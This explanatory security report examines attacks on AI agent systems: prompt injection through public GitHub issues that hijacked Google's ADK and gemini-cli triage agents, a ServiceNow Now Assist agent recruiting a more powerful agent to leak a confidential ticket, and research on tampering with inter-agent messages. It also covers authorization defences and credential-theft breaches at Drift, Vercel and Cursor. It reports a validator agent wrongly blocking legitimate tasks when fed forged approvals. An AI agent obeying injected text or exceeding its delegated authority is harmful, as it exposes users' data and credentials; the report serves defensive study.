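The permissions of adk-bot's token are not public, so nobody outside Google knows how much damage a thief could have done with it. The repair workflow declared permission to write to the repository, but this doesn't show that an attacker could have changed ADK's code directly. The declaration governs a temporary token that GitHub creates for each job, and the workflow used adk-bot's own token instead.

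Lisichkin found no public evidence that the token could add code to the main branch, the version the project is built from. The article is inconsistent here, since its timeline describes the token as "broadly scoped". The cloud key's permissions are also hard to assess. Google told Pillar that the service account could use Vertex AI, Google's platform for AI models, in a project set aside for managing GitHub. Google did not disclose any broader permissions, according to The Hacker News' *Google Deletes 3 ADK AI Workflows After Malicious GitHub Issue* (2026).

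Google deleted the two new workflows and a related one for analysing pull requests.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Pillar reports the first path |
| 5 June | Pillar reports the second path |
| 9 June | Date on Google's patch deleting the three workflows |
| 2 July | Pillar confirms that the workflows are gone |
| 9 July | Google declines to pay a reward for the first report but says it has hardened the repository |
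| 21 July | Google confirms that it has fixed the second path |
| 3 August | Pillar publishes both findings |

The Hacker News checked the repository on 4 August and found none of the three files. Pillar recommends that similar projects give each bot its own identity, limit its token's permissions and the tools it can use, and start privileged jobs with a signal that untrusted text cannot produce.

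### How far Google's reply answers the finding

In response to the first report, Google's reward panel said that a maintainer would still have had to merge the malicious code. Its programme does not pay for attacks that depend on deceiving a person in this way. In response to the second report, Google said that code also goes through an internal import and review before it reaches its codebase. Google had not decided on a reward for that report when Pillar published.

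The reply is a good answer to the suggestion that an outsider could have slipped malicious code into ADK without help. Pillar did not show that this was possible through either path, and Lisichkin credits human review and Google's other safeguards with preventing a compromise of the repository.

Requiring a maintainer to merge the code is a weaker defence against the forged approval, because the forgery targets the person whose judgement is supposed to stop the attack. A maintainer who relied on the automated review might miss malicious code that they might have found by reading every line. The requirement doesn't protect against the credential theft, because the attacker would have the token and the cloud key before anyone reviewed the code.

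Google's reply also addresses only the consequences of the fault, which was that an outsider could start a job meant for insiders. Google went further in its repair and deleted the workflows because, according to the attached note, they processed untrusted text while holding broad credentials.

### The related finding in gemini-cli

A few months earlier, Pillar had found a similar weakness in the repository of gemini-cli, Google's command-line coding agent. *My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, 2026) explains that a public issue could hijack the repository's triage agent and make it send out a token stored on the machine. The attacker could use this token to start another workflow and steal a second token, which gave permission to change the project's code. Most of this attack is credential theft, because it involves only one agent and the attacker uses the stolen tokens directly.

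Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* reports another attack on gemini-cli, in which a public issue led to editing rights over a Google Cloud project. Pillar reproduced the full attack on copies of the workflows, with a weakened system prompt. It also tested the first step on another live Google repository, where the triage agent published real secrets in an issue. Google released a fix on 24 April 2026.

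### ServiceNow's Now Assist

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage IT support and other internal work, and Now Assist is its set of AI features. In 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni used a Now Assist agent with few powers to recruit a more powerful one.

By default, agents that a company deployed to the same channel joined the same team and could find each other, even if no one had placed them in a shared workflow. If an agent could not complete a task, an orchestrator searched the team for one that could. AppOmni notes that many administrators did not know about this background process.

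For the test, Costello deployed two of ServiceNow's standard agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One agent read and categorised support tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. Costello then used an ordinary account, which could create tickets but not read other people's, to submit a ticket with hidden instructions. When the administrator had the first agent process the ticket, it got help from the second. Together they copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the submitted one, where the ordinary user could read them.

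The agents had access to the confidential ticket because they ran with the administrator's permissions. By default, Now Assist agents use the permissions of the person who starts the task, regardless of who wrote the text the agents read. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout the test. In other tests, agents emailed the contents of records out of the system and gave a malicious user the administrator role, which turned the confused deputy attack into ordinary privilege escalation.

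ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and it updated its documentation. Costello agreed that this was not a bug, but told The Hacker News (2025) that the behaviour was alarming because it followed from default settings. The attack works only if the agents' tools can act without a person's approval. AppOmni therefore advises companies to require approval for powerful tools and to put agents with different duties in separate teams.

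AppOmni had a commercial interest in the finding, since in November 2025 it announced a product that blocks such attacks on ServiceNow's agents (AppOmni, 2025). It reports no success rates, so the test shows that the attack is possible but not how reliably it works. ServiceNow's reply supports the central point, since the company did not dispute that its agents could recruit each other in this way.

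### Pillar's claim to be first

Pillar, which sells security products for automated workflows like Google's, describes the ADK case as the first practical, real-world exploitation of one agent through another in a production system. But AppOmni's finding, which concerned a commercial product, appeared about nine months earlier. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (January 2026) also describes an earlier laboratory attack, in which a search agent manipulated a smart-lock agent into performing privileged actions. The attack worked both with a malicious search agent and with an honest one that had read planted instructions.

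Pillar's claim may still hold in a narrow sense, because Pillar found the fault in automation that Google was using, whereas Costello set up agents for a test. But Pillar demonstrated the first path in a replica. The Hacker News asked where Pillar had demonstrated the second path and had received no answer when it published.

Researchers demonstrated both the ADK and Now Assist attacks, and there is no public evidence that criminals used either. Other people had tried to inject instructions into the ADK repository's agents, according to Lisichkin, who sent Google a log of the attempts. The OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI harms, classes the case as an incident, which could mislead readers into thinking that an attacker had broken in.

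### What the cases share

In all three real cases, the system correctly checked the deputy or the person it was working for, but not the person who had supplied the request.

| Case | What the attacker could do directly | Deputy | What the system checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tymshare's compiler | Run the compiler and name a file | The compiler | Whether the compiler could write to the directory |
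| Google's ADK repository | Open an issue or pull request | An agent posting as adk-bot | Whether the account that commented was trusted |
| ServiceNow's Now Assist | Create a ticket | Agents working for an administrator | Whether the administrator had access to the records |

The deputies also became dangerous because they were connected to something else. The compiler's output code was safe until engineers added the licence. In Google's repository, an agent only labelled pull requests and posted comments, but a comment from a trusted account could start a powerful workflow. ServiceNow's categorising agent could do little by itself, but it could call on an agent that changed records. A security review that examined each component separately could easily miss such a fault.

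Google's triage agent acted under its own account, which had more authority than the outsiders whose text it read, while ServiceNow's agents used the permissions of the person who started the task. ServiceNow's approach would have protected Tymshare's billing file, because the compiler would have had only the customer's access. It failed in Now Assist because one person started the task and another wrote the instructions. Hardy mentioned this related problem in 1988 and compared it to a Trojan horse, a program that misuses the authority of whoever runs it. Neither approach is therefore enough for an agent that reads other people's text, unless the system also authorises each request according to its source.

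## Proving who sent a request and deciding whether it is allowed

When the invented shop's payment agent receives an approval for a £900 refund, it needs to check whether the review agent sent it and whether the customer is owed £900. Cryptography can establish the sender quite reliably, but whether the customer is owed the money depends on the shop's rules and the order record.

### Forged, altered and genuine messages

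A false approval can reach the payment agent in three ways. Someone may forge an approval under the review agent's name, or alter a genuine one on its way, changing £40 to £900. The approval may also arrive exactly as the review agent sent it, but after an attacker has misled or taken over that agent. The workflow in Google's Agent Development Kit repository had this last problem. It correctly recognised adk-bot's account, but an outsider had supplied the words.

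With mutual TLS (Transport Layer Security), each side of a connection proves that it holds the private key belonging to its certificate. The two sides then encrypt their messages, and the connection fails if anyone on the network changes one. This protects messages only between the two ends of that connection, so a message queue or orchestrator that relays an approval can read and change it.

A digital signature protects the message itself. The review agent computes the signature from the approval's content and a secret key, and the payment agent can check it no matter how many relays the approval has passed through. Changing one character of the approval makes the check fail. But a signed approval stays valid if someone sends it again, so a thief could collect the same £40 several times. A single-use token prevents this because it contains a number that the recipient accepts only once. The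 shop can also tie the token to one order and one amount.

The table shows what each control stops when the attacker has no agent's secret key.

| Failure | Mutual TLS | Signed message | Signed single-use token tied to order and amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger poses as the review agent | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Someone on the network alters an approval | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
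| A relay alters an approval | Does not stop it | Stops it | Stops it |
| A relay sends an old approval again | Does not stop it | Does not stop it | Stops it |
| A compromised review agent approves a false refund | Does not stop it | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |

### What an attacker can do by controlling messages

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack called agent-in-the-middle. The attacker controls only the messages that reach one agent in a team, the victim, and knows the team's task but not how it is organised. The attacker uses a language model that reads the intercepted messages, assesses how well its earlier instructions worked and writes new ones for the victim. The victim's replies then influence the other agents.

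The researchers built teams of GPT-4o agents in two frameworks, AutoGen and Camel, and had them answer multiple-choice science questions and write short programs. The attacker tried to make a team either refuse its task or produce a particular wrong result, such as a program with an added function that scans the user's files. Success rates ranged from 40.7% to 99.3%.

Teams arranged in a chain were the easiest to steer, and produced the chosen wrong result in 77.4% to 98.5% of cases. Open discussion gave some protection on the multiple-choice questions, probably because other agents could object to a wrong answer. But that protection depended on whom the attacker targeted. In AutoGen, success on biology questions rose from 43.9% to 95.3% when the attacker targeted the third speaker instead of the second. (The paper's tables disagree about which Camel figures belong to which arrangement, so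 AutoGen is the safer guide here.)

He and colleagues also attacked MetaGPT and ChatDev, two existing systems for writing software. In MetaGPT, the attack succeeded at least 75.7% of the time, whichever agent it targeted. In ChatDev, it never succeeded through the agents playing the chief executive and chief product officer, but it succeeded 45.4% to 69.3% of the time through the two agents involved in coding. The researchers attribute ChatDev's partial resistance to the fixed goal and output of each phase. The shop could apply the same idea by having the review agent send only an order number, an amount and a decision, which leaves little room for persuasion.

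The instructions in that attack are often conspicuous. In *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (AAAI 2026), Yan, Zhang and colleagues tried to make tampering harder to notice. They trained a small language model to plan a series of minor changes over several rounds. Each altered message had to stay close to the original in meaning and wording, and a larger model inspected every message for tampering.

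Across six sets of tasks and three team structures, the attack succeeded in 71.8% to 95.3% of cases. It scored between 67.5% and 82.6% for stealthiness, based on the larger model's inspection, compared with 12.1% to 48.5% for the older agent-in-the-middle attack. The success rates are harder to compare because the new attack could choose a goal for each task, while the older one had a fixed goal.

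Neither study signed or encrypted the messages, so the figures measure what an attacker can do after gaining control of a link, not how hard it is to gain control. Yan and colleagues note that agents in many current frameworks run in one software environment and exchange messages through function calls, so there is no network link to intercept. The danger is greater when agents run on separate servers.

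The most useful result for defenders is that the inspecting model failed because it had to judge whether a message looked suspicious, and a message with a small, fluent change often did not. A signature check would reject the altered message however plausible it looked, provided the sender had signed the original and the attacker did not have the key.

### An experiment with a compromised reviewer

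Signatures do not help when the reviewer itself is compromised. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, studied this case in a system much like the shop's refund chain. It has four parts:

- The Supervisor, which is ordinary code, passes each task along in a fixed order.
- The Researcher retrieves documents and summarises them.
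- The Validator approves or refuses the task.
- The Executor carries out approved actions on a database of 1,000 email records.

The researchers wrote 60 tasks, 36 legitimate and 24 unsafe. They ran each condition with three random seeds, for 180 trials in total. The Researcher and the Validator both ran on the same language model, Gemma 4.

Two checks protected the Executor. The first required a signed, single-use token tied to the task. The second was a "policy oracle", separate code that looked up whether the requested action was permitted. The oracle never read the retrieved documents, so text in them could not influence its decisions.

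In the attack the paper calls memory poisoning, a compromised routine replaced the Validator and forged approvals. It held the signing key, so it could produce valid tokens. In the other attack, the Validator worked normally, but the Researcher retrieved a document containing a claim that the task was already approved.

| Attack | Token and policy checks | Unsafe tasks carried out | Unsafe tasks that got past review | Legitimate tasks blocked |
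|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned memory | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Poisoned memory | On | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forged approval in a document | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Forged approval in a document | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |

With poisoned memory, the reviewer stayed compromised in every trial, but the checks prevented every unsafe action. Safin and colleagues count bypassed reviews separately because a company that counted only unsafe actions would record none and might not notice that its reviewer no longer worked.

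The 100% and 0% results both follow partly from the experiment's design. The compromised routine approved tasks without consulting a language model, so its success does not show how easily a real model could be manipulated into approving them. In the main runs, the policy oracle used the same labels that the researchers used to score the results. They repeated the test with a check that used a hand-written list of permitted actions and had no access to those labels, and unsafe actions stayed at 0%. However, the same team had written both the tasks and the list, and the list matched the labels on all 60 tasks. A company's policy is likely to have gaps that this list did not.

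The researchers then tested each check alone against the attacker who held the signing key. The token made no difference, because the attacker could sign a valid one. The policy oracle stopped every unsafe action. This comparison used a single seed. The researchers did not test tokens against an attacker without the key, who could not forge one, so the result does not show that tokens are useless.

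Their tokens also used HMAC, in which the same secret creates and checks a signature, so any component that can check a token can also forge one. Public-key signatures avoid this by using separate keys, but a compromised Validator would still have its own signing key.

In the trials with forged approvals, the Validator never approved an unsafe task, even with both checks off, but the forgeries made it refuse many legitimate ones. It blocked 64 of 108 legitimate trials with the checks off and 53 with them on. The checks cannot explain the difference, because they act only after the Validator has approved something. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt the shop could therefore plant clumsy forgeries in its documents to make the Validator block legitimate tasks.

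The researchers added a filter that removed claims of prior approval before the Validator read them, which cut the share of legitimate tasks blocked from 49.1% to 7.4%. But without the obvious forgery to alert it, the Validator approved 4.2% of unsafe tasks, which the policy oracle stopped.

The experiment used one model, one system design and a small set of tasks. The share of legitimate tasks blocked varied widely between seeds, with a 95% confidence interval from 28.1% to 70.0% when the checks were on. The forged approvals were so blatant that the filter identified all of them in a separate test of 120 documents, half of which contained one. A subtler forgery might get past both the filter and the Validator, though the policy oracle would still refuse an action outside its list.

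### Permissions shared by requester, agent and task

An independent check needs a rule for deciding what to allow. One rule is that a delegated request gets only the permissions that the requester, the agent and the task have in common:

allowed = P(requester) ∩ P(agent) ∩ P(task).

P stands for a set of permissions, and ∩ means the permissions that the sets share. Suppose the customer who hid a £900 refund request in a complaint about a £40 lamp has also bought a £60 kettle.

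| Source of the limit | What it permits |
|---|---|
| Customer | Refunds on the customer's own orders, up to the price paid |
| Payment agent | Refunds of up to £1,000 on any order |
| Task | One refund for the lamp |
| All three together | One refund of up to £40 for the lamp |

The £900 refund is within the payment agent's own limit but exceeds the customer's. A refund for the kettle is within both limits but outside the task. The rule would still allow a £40 refund for a lamp that isn't really broken.

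The shop has to describe permissions in terms it can compare. Customers have no right to operate the payment agent, so if the shop compared which tools each party may use, it would find none in common and block every refund. The shop must instead record what each customer is entitled to receive. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) explains that narrowing permissions requires ordering them, and that this ordering differs between fields. Someone has to decide, for example, whether permission to give store credit is narrower than permission to refund money.

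The task limit must also come from a reliable source. If the support agent wrote it after reading the complaint, the hidden text could change the task to a £900 refund. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) has the person who starts the session declare the task in advance, and no model can change it afterwards. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that a system may use a model to choose the initial permissions, then use cryptography to stop later handovers from expanding them. The cryptography is of little use if the model chose those permissions badly.

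Models can still help to tighten permissions. In one set-up in *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether limits survive handovers between agents, a model proposes stricter limits for each sub-agent, and ordinary code discards any proposal that would loosen them.

Muruaga applies the intersection at every handover and proves that an agent's blast radius cannot grow along the chain. If BR(i) is everything the agent at position i can reach, then

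BR(i) ⊆ BR(i − 1),

which means that each agent can reach at most what the one before it could. Each agent receives the overlap between its own role's permissions and those of its predecessor, and an overlap cannot contain anything that the predecessor lacked. The system also sets a budget for potential damage, and whatever earlier agents have used counts against later ones. The blast radius may stay the same size, however, if an orchestrator passes on everything it has. The proof also covers only calls that go through the system's checks. A payment agent with its own key to the bank could bypass them.

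The intersection rule does not prevent harmful combinations of permitted actions. An agent that may read customer records and send emails, for example, can leak the records by emailing them. Muruaga's system therefore tracks what has happened in a session and blocks combinations that the company has forbidden.

Muruaga tested the system by inserting the attacker's tool call into an agent's work, as if the model were fully compromised. In 609 such cases from the AgentDojo benchmark, the success rate for data theft and fraudulent transfers fell to 0%, from 75% to 100% depending on the domain. For attacks that altered records or bookings, it fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. On another benchmark, 60.4% of attacks that needed only one harmful action still succeeded, because the system does not check details such as who receives a payment. An attacker could also read data in one session and send it out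 in another.

These results come from synthetic benchmarks and attacks that Muruaga designed. They are good evidence that the rules work when they match the attack, but weaker evidence about attackers who adapt to the rules.

### Stale "allow" decisions

An "allow" decision becomes stale when the facts behind it change but the system still relies on it. Suppose the review agent approves the lamp refund at 9:00. At 9:05 an employee refunds the same lamp by phone, and at 9:10 the payment agent acts on the earlier approval. The signature is genuine, the token is unused and the amount is within the limit, so only rechecking the order record would prevent a second payment.

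The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that if a system checks permissions only at start-up, attackers can exploit decisions that are out of date. They recommend a central policy decision point, a service that verifies identity and permission for every request. Muruaga's design pairs this service with a gateway between the agents and their tools. A hijacked model may still produce a harmful call, but the gateway does not forward it.

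*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that the decision to allow a request should be made when the tool is called, using a record of who delegated authority to whom and a record of where the content behind the request came from. In the lamp case, the first record would trace the refund to the customer. The second would show that the £900 came from the text of a complaint rather than the order record, which is a good reason to refuse the request.

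Even if the gateway checks every call, two agents could request a refund for the same lamp at the same moment, and both requests could pass before either payment appears in the record. Muruaga's guarantees hold only if the gateway processes such requests one at a time. The system also refuses an action if it cannot reach the store where it keeps evidence. This prevents unrecorded payments, but a fault in that store would also stop legitimate refunds.

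An agent's permissions may also need to change when it comes under suspicion. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes cancelling active tokens along the whole delegation chain when monitoring flags suspicious behaviour. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) considers whether such a warning should restrict agents further down the chain before anyone revokes a credential.

### Grants that depend on a trust score

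In October 2026, Nipu and colleagues published a trust-gated controller that recalculates an agent's permissions at every step and withdraws any permission whose trust thresholds the agent no longer meets.

A low score on one layer of trust reduces the scores of the layers that depend on it. If a layer has score T and depends on another layer with score U, the controller uses

T × (1 − C(1 − U)),

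where C is the strength of the dependence, from 0 to 1. Suppose an agent scores 0.9 for behaviour but only 0.3 for the reliability of its information. With C = 1, its usable behaviour score falls to 0.27.

Nipu and colleagues prove that when every other layer depends on information reliability, a reliability score of at most δ limits the combined score to at most κδ, where κ depends on how the controller weights the layers. With five equal weights and the setting from the paper's simulation, κ is about 1.31. A reliability score of 0.3 then limits the combined score to about 0.39, and the controller withdraws every permission with a higher threshold. The proof takes the scores as given, so the limit offers no protection if a compromised agent continues to pass the reliability checks.

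The only evidence on speed comes from a simulation of a single agent, which used random successes and failures in place of a language model. The controller withdrew the risky permission an average of 3.1 steps after the simulated compromise. This may overstate how quickly a real system would react. At the simulation's settings, three bad results change a layer's score only slightly, so the combined score was probably already near the threshold. With so little margin, the controller would sometimes withdraw permissions from honest agents too, and the paper does not report how often that happened.

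A trust score also cannot replace checking each request. The payment agent may have an excellent record, but the customer with the lamp is still owed no more than £40.

### The Five Eyes advice on agent identity

The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners appeared on 1 May 2026. According to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, it was the first on agentic AI from the Five Eyes, the five countries' intelligence alliance. Its advice on identity includes these measures:

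- Give each agent its own identity and keys.
- Keep a registry of approved agents, refuse any agent or key that is not on it, and regularly compare it with the agents actually running.
- Use mutual TLS for all calls between agents and to services.
- Replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job ends.
- Require fresh cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged call.
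- Make agents prove that they are running the expected, unmodified code.
- Prevent agents from changing their own privileges, and record each delegation with an expiry time.

Separate keys and short lifetimes limit what a thief can do with a stolen credential. Requiring proof that code is unmodified can expose some tampering with components. An agent whose instructions have been hijacked still passes all these identity checks, because its keys and code are unchanged. The shop would then have to rely on the guidance's other advice, which includes checking permission for each request and requiring a person's approval for high-impact actions.

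The guidance also recommends mutual TLS to ensure "non-repudiation", meaning that a sender cannot later deny sending a message. TLS does not provide this by itself, because it protects the connection but does not sign each message. To prove later that the review agent had approved a particular refund, the shop would need to keep signed approvals.

### Delay, policy-writing and blocked work

The permission check takes very little time. In Muruaga's test on an otherwise idle laptop, 99% of checks took 0.24 milliseconds or less. This excludes network traffic, requests to a separate policy service and writing to the evidence store, all of which a company would probably need. Even with these included, the total should usually be short compared with the time a language model takes to answer. The filter that Safin and colleagues added is slower because it requires another model call, and human approval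 can take much longer.

Writing the policy takes more effort. For each domain, Muruaga sorted the tools' actions into six to nine types, then listed three to nine forbidden pairs and up to eight longer forbidden sequences. Lists this short are manageable, but a mistake can be serious. Removing one forbidden pair raised the success rate of data theft in one benchmark from 0% to 39.9%. In another benchmark, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks got through because the classification treated tools that send data out as tools that only write it.

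Blocked work is the most visible drawback. In tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of user tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions. Even with approvals, completion of banking tasks fell from 68.8% to 58.8%, while travel tasks were almost unaffected. Progent, a different permission system, had similar completion rates in the two domains where Muruaga compared the systems, so the loss is probably not specific to one design.

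Strict blocking is probably worth these drawbacks for the shop's payment agent. Wrongly blocking a refund takes up staff time and annoys a customer, but the shop may never recover money sent to a fraudster. Strict blocking is harder to justify for an agent that only drafts replies for staff to read. Muruaga's system can record actions outside the declared task without blocking them, so the shop could start in that mode and correct its task descriptions before they hold up real refunds.

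## Access tokens that connect one company's services to another's

The invented shop can put a gateway in front of its own agents and check every request. It has less control over the outside chat service, whose token for the customer database is stored on another company's servers, where a thief might copy it. In August 2025, an attacker used stolen tokens against customers of Drift, a sales chat product. In 2026, attackers also used stolen credentials to move from one company to another in two large cases, at Vercel and Cursor. In the $6.3 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the attackers moved between computers inside one company, partly through an internal AI tool.

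### How a consent screen becomes a lasting grant

Suppose an employee of the shop tries a new AI tool that writes presentations, signs in with a work Google account and approves the tool's request to read email and files. If the shop's administrators let staff approve outside applications, nobody else has to agree. Google then issues access and refresh tokens. Even if the employee stops using the tool, its maker can keep renewing its access until someone revokes the grant or the refresh token stops working.

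Most of the risk comes from where the tokens are kept. Agarwal points out in *What the Vercel Context AI incident means for you* that the application stores them on its own servers so that it can act for the employee. A thief who copies the tokens from those servers doesn't need to log in, so the employee's password and second factor give no protection.

The OAuth standard ties a refresh token to one application, and an application that has a secret must present it with the token. This stops an attacker who has only the refresh token, but one who has broken into the application maker's servers may find the secret there as well.

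An attacker can also get a token directly from its user. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a group that ran a fake sign-up page for a club of AI users. The page tricked visitors into pasting data that contained an active access token, so the group didn't need the visitors' passwords or second factors.

Many connections between companies use an API key instead of a consent screen. One company creates the key, a string of characters that works much like a token, and gives it to the other. The key may never expire, and anyone who has it can usually use it without logging in.

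### Why one vendor's breach reaches its customers

If the chat company serves 500 shops, it stores a token for each one. An attacker who wanted all 500 customer databases could break into the chat company once, which is far less work than tricking an employee of each shop out of a password and a login code. A shop with excellent security is then as exposed as a careless one, unless it gave its token fewer permissions.

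Attackers broke into Braintrust, which makes software that companies use to test AI applications. Braintrust stored its customers' keys for AI models, and it warned every customer administrator with such a key, although it had not found widespread exposure. A security executive told SecurityWeek that the keys probably included those of Box, Cloudflare, Dropbox, Notion and Stripe.

The damage may go further if the stolen data contains more credentials. People paste passwords into support tickets and keys into conversations with AI assistants. An attacker whose token can only read these records may therefore find a credential that allows changes to another system.

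### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent sold by Salesloft. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept records of their own customers and sales. Salesforce trusted the tokens that Drift presented, and Drift's systems held tokens for all these customers.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is Google's account of the breach. From 8 August until at least 18 August 2025, an attacker whom Google tracks as UNC6395 used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The account does not explain how the attacker obtained the tokens.

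The attacker first counted the records of customer accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases. They then retrieved users' names, email addresses, phone numbers and last login times, and up to 10,000 support cases at once. They searched the stolen data for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud service and access tokens for Snowflake, a service that stores company data. Google concluded that the attacker's main aim was to collect credentials.

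This search made the breach harder to end. If an engineer at one of the affected companies had pasted an Amazon key into a support case, the key would keep working after Salesforce stopped accepting Drift's tokens. Each customer had to check its own records to find out what else the thief could access.

The attacker also deleted the query jobs, the entries Salesforce keeps for large exports. This did not affect the logs, so customers could still investigate which data the attacker had requested.

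*Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2026) describes how quickly the theft could happen. Foulger works for Darktrace, which sells security monitoring and had two affected customers. At one of them, the attacker logged in through the Drift connection, queried the support cases, started a bulk export job and sent a deletion request, all within a minute. The login came from an internet address that Google also lists for the campaign, which is evidence that the login was part of it.

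On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app store. At that point Salesloft believed that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe.

Google found on 28 August that this was wrong, because the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift Email, another integration, and had used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. According to Foulger, Google later said it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though fewer may have lost data.

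The tokens' permissions let the attacker reach only the email accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, not other accounts at the same company. Permissions limited the damage much less in Salesforce, because the connection could read large parts of a company's customer records.

### Context.ai and Vercel, April 2026

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. An attacker reached Vercel's systems through Context.ai, a small company whose AI Office Suite let agents write documents and take actions in a user's other applications.

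The security company Trend Micro traces the attack to an infection at Context.ai in about February 2026 with Lumma Stealer, a program that steals credentials. In March, Context.ai discovered that someone had broken into its cloud systems. It hired investigators, informed one customer it had identified as affected, and shut the product down. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), published on 19 April, says the intruder had probably also stolen users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown. Context.ai learned this partly from information Vercel supplied.

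Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, but at least one Vercel employee had signed up for its AI Office Suite with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions. That employee's consent created a trust relationship between the two companies. Context.ai says Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee give an outside application such broad access.

According to Vercel's security bulletin (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account and moved from there into Vercel's internal systems. Neither company explains how the attacker took over the Google account. A stolen OAuth token lets its holder use an account within the permissions granted, which may not amount to taking it over.

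Inside Vercel, the attacker read customers' environment variables. These settings store values a program needs when it runs, often including database passwords and API keys. Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* calls the case a double supply chain attack because the attacker went from Context.ai to its users and then to Vercel's customers.

A storage option limited the damage. Customers could mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevents anyone from reading its value back, and Vercel reported exposure only of unmarked variables. But the mark showed only how Vercel stored a value, so an unmarked variable could still contain an important key, and customers who had never used the option were not protected by it. Vercel has since introduced stronger default settings.

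Vercel also checked the software packages it publishes for other developers and found no tampering. It first identified a limited group of affected customers, then found a few more accounts in a wider review of its logs. It closed the incident on 16 October.

### Fireworks AI and Cursor, October 2026

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI agents. It used Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for others, and had given it an API key to a storage area where the two companies shared data. The key could read files but not change them. Even so, the attacker was eventually able to publish malicious software to Cursor's users, in four steps:

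1. The attacker obtained the key from Fireworks and copied the shared files. They contained records of sessions with Cursor's coding agents, mostly from 2025, and some of the records included working credentials.
2. These credentials opened several online services that Cursor used internally. The attacker took archived code, some customer support data and credentials that users had sent to the support team.
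3. Another credential from the stolen internal data gave access to the servers behind Cursor's marketplace for extensions, which are add-ons to the editor.
4. On 29 October, the attacker replaced copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension there with a malicious version, which tried to set up lasting remote access to the user's computer.

Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, quotes Cursor's notice for most of this chain, and Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* gives more detail on the stolen data. The fake extension had the same identifier as the real one, so a developer who updated Claude Code through Cursor would have had little reason to suspect it. It was available for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users.

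The case shows that a "read-only" key can lead to more damage than its label suggests. The permission worked as Cursor intended, and nobody used the key to alter a file. But the files contained credentials with other permissions, which a review of the key's settings alone would not have found. According to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*, the records came from less than 0.05% of Cursor's users, and the exposed credentials affected less than 0.01% of its customers.

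Several things limited the damage. The shared files contained nothing from users who had turned on Cursor's Privacy Mode, and the attacker did not reach customers' code repositories or the systems that deliver the editor. Cursor's monitoring had detected unusual activity, and the company had revoked the Fireworks key and replaced the exposed credentials, but the attacker already had a credential that could publish to the marketplace. The last step would have failed on most Windows and Mac computers. CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* reports that this step needed administrator rights, which the extension normally lacked, and that the malicious code contained errors.

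Cursor was not the only Fireworks customer to lose data. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, compares the companies' notices:

- Fireworks discovered on 6 October that someone was misusing its internal credentials.
- On 7 October, an attacker used the vendor's valid credentials to read driving licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for it. Uber is notifying nearly 150,000 drivers, according to Inc. Russia.
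- On 24 October, an attacker reached Fireworks' development machines through another company that hosted them.
- On 2 November, Fireworks told Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, that its data was involved. The attacker had taken transcripts of conversations with Notion's AI.

David notes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three customers' losses. Fireworks also has not explained how someone first obtained its internal credentials. As with Drift, the first description of the damage was too narrow. Fireworks initially said it had no evidence of access to customers' datasets, but corrected this on 9 November.

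### The internal AI tool at Binance, October 2026

The attack on Binance began with malicious software on employees' computers. The attackers then exploited trust between Binance's own systems and did not depend on another company's token.

According to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), which summarises Binance's incident report, the attackers first reached an engineer on the team that runs the exchange's wallet systems. In June, the engineer downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software, while trying to install an AI coding tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers already knew the engineer's job and who their colleagues were.

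In September, the attackers approached another engineer through a job-hunting site. After two rounds of interviews for a fake job, the engineer downloaded a "coding assignment" containing malware onto a work computer. On 20 October, the attackers used this computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of two other engineers' devices. One of those devices had permission to deploy containers, which are packages of software that run on a company's servers.

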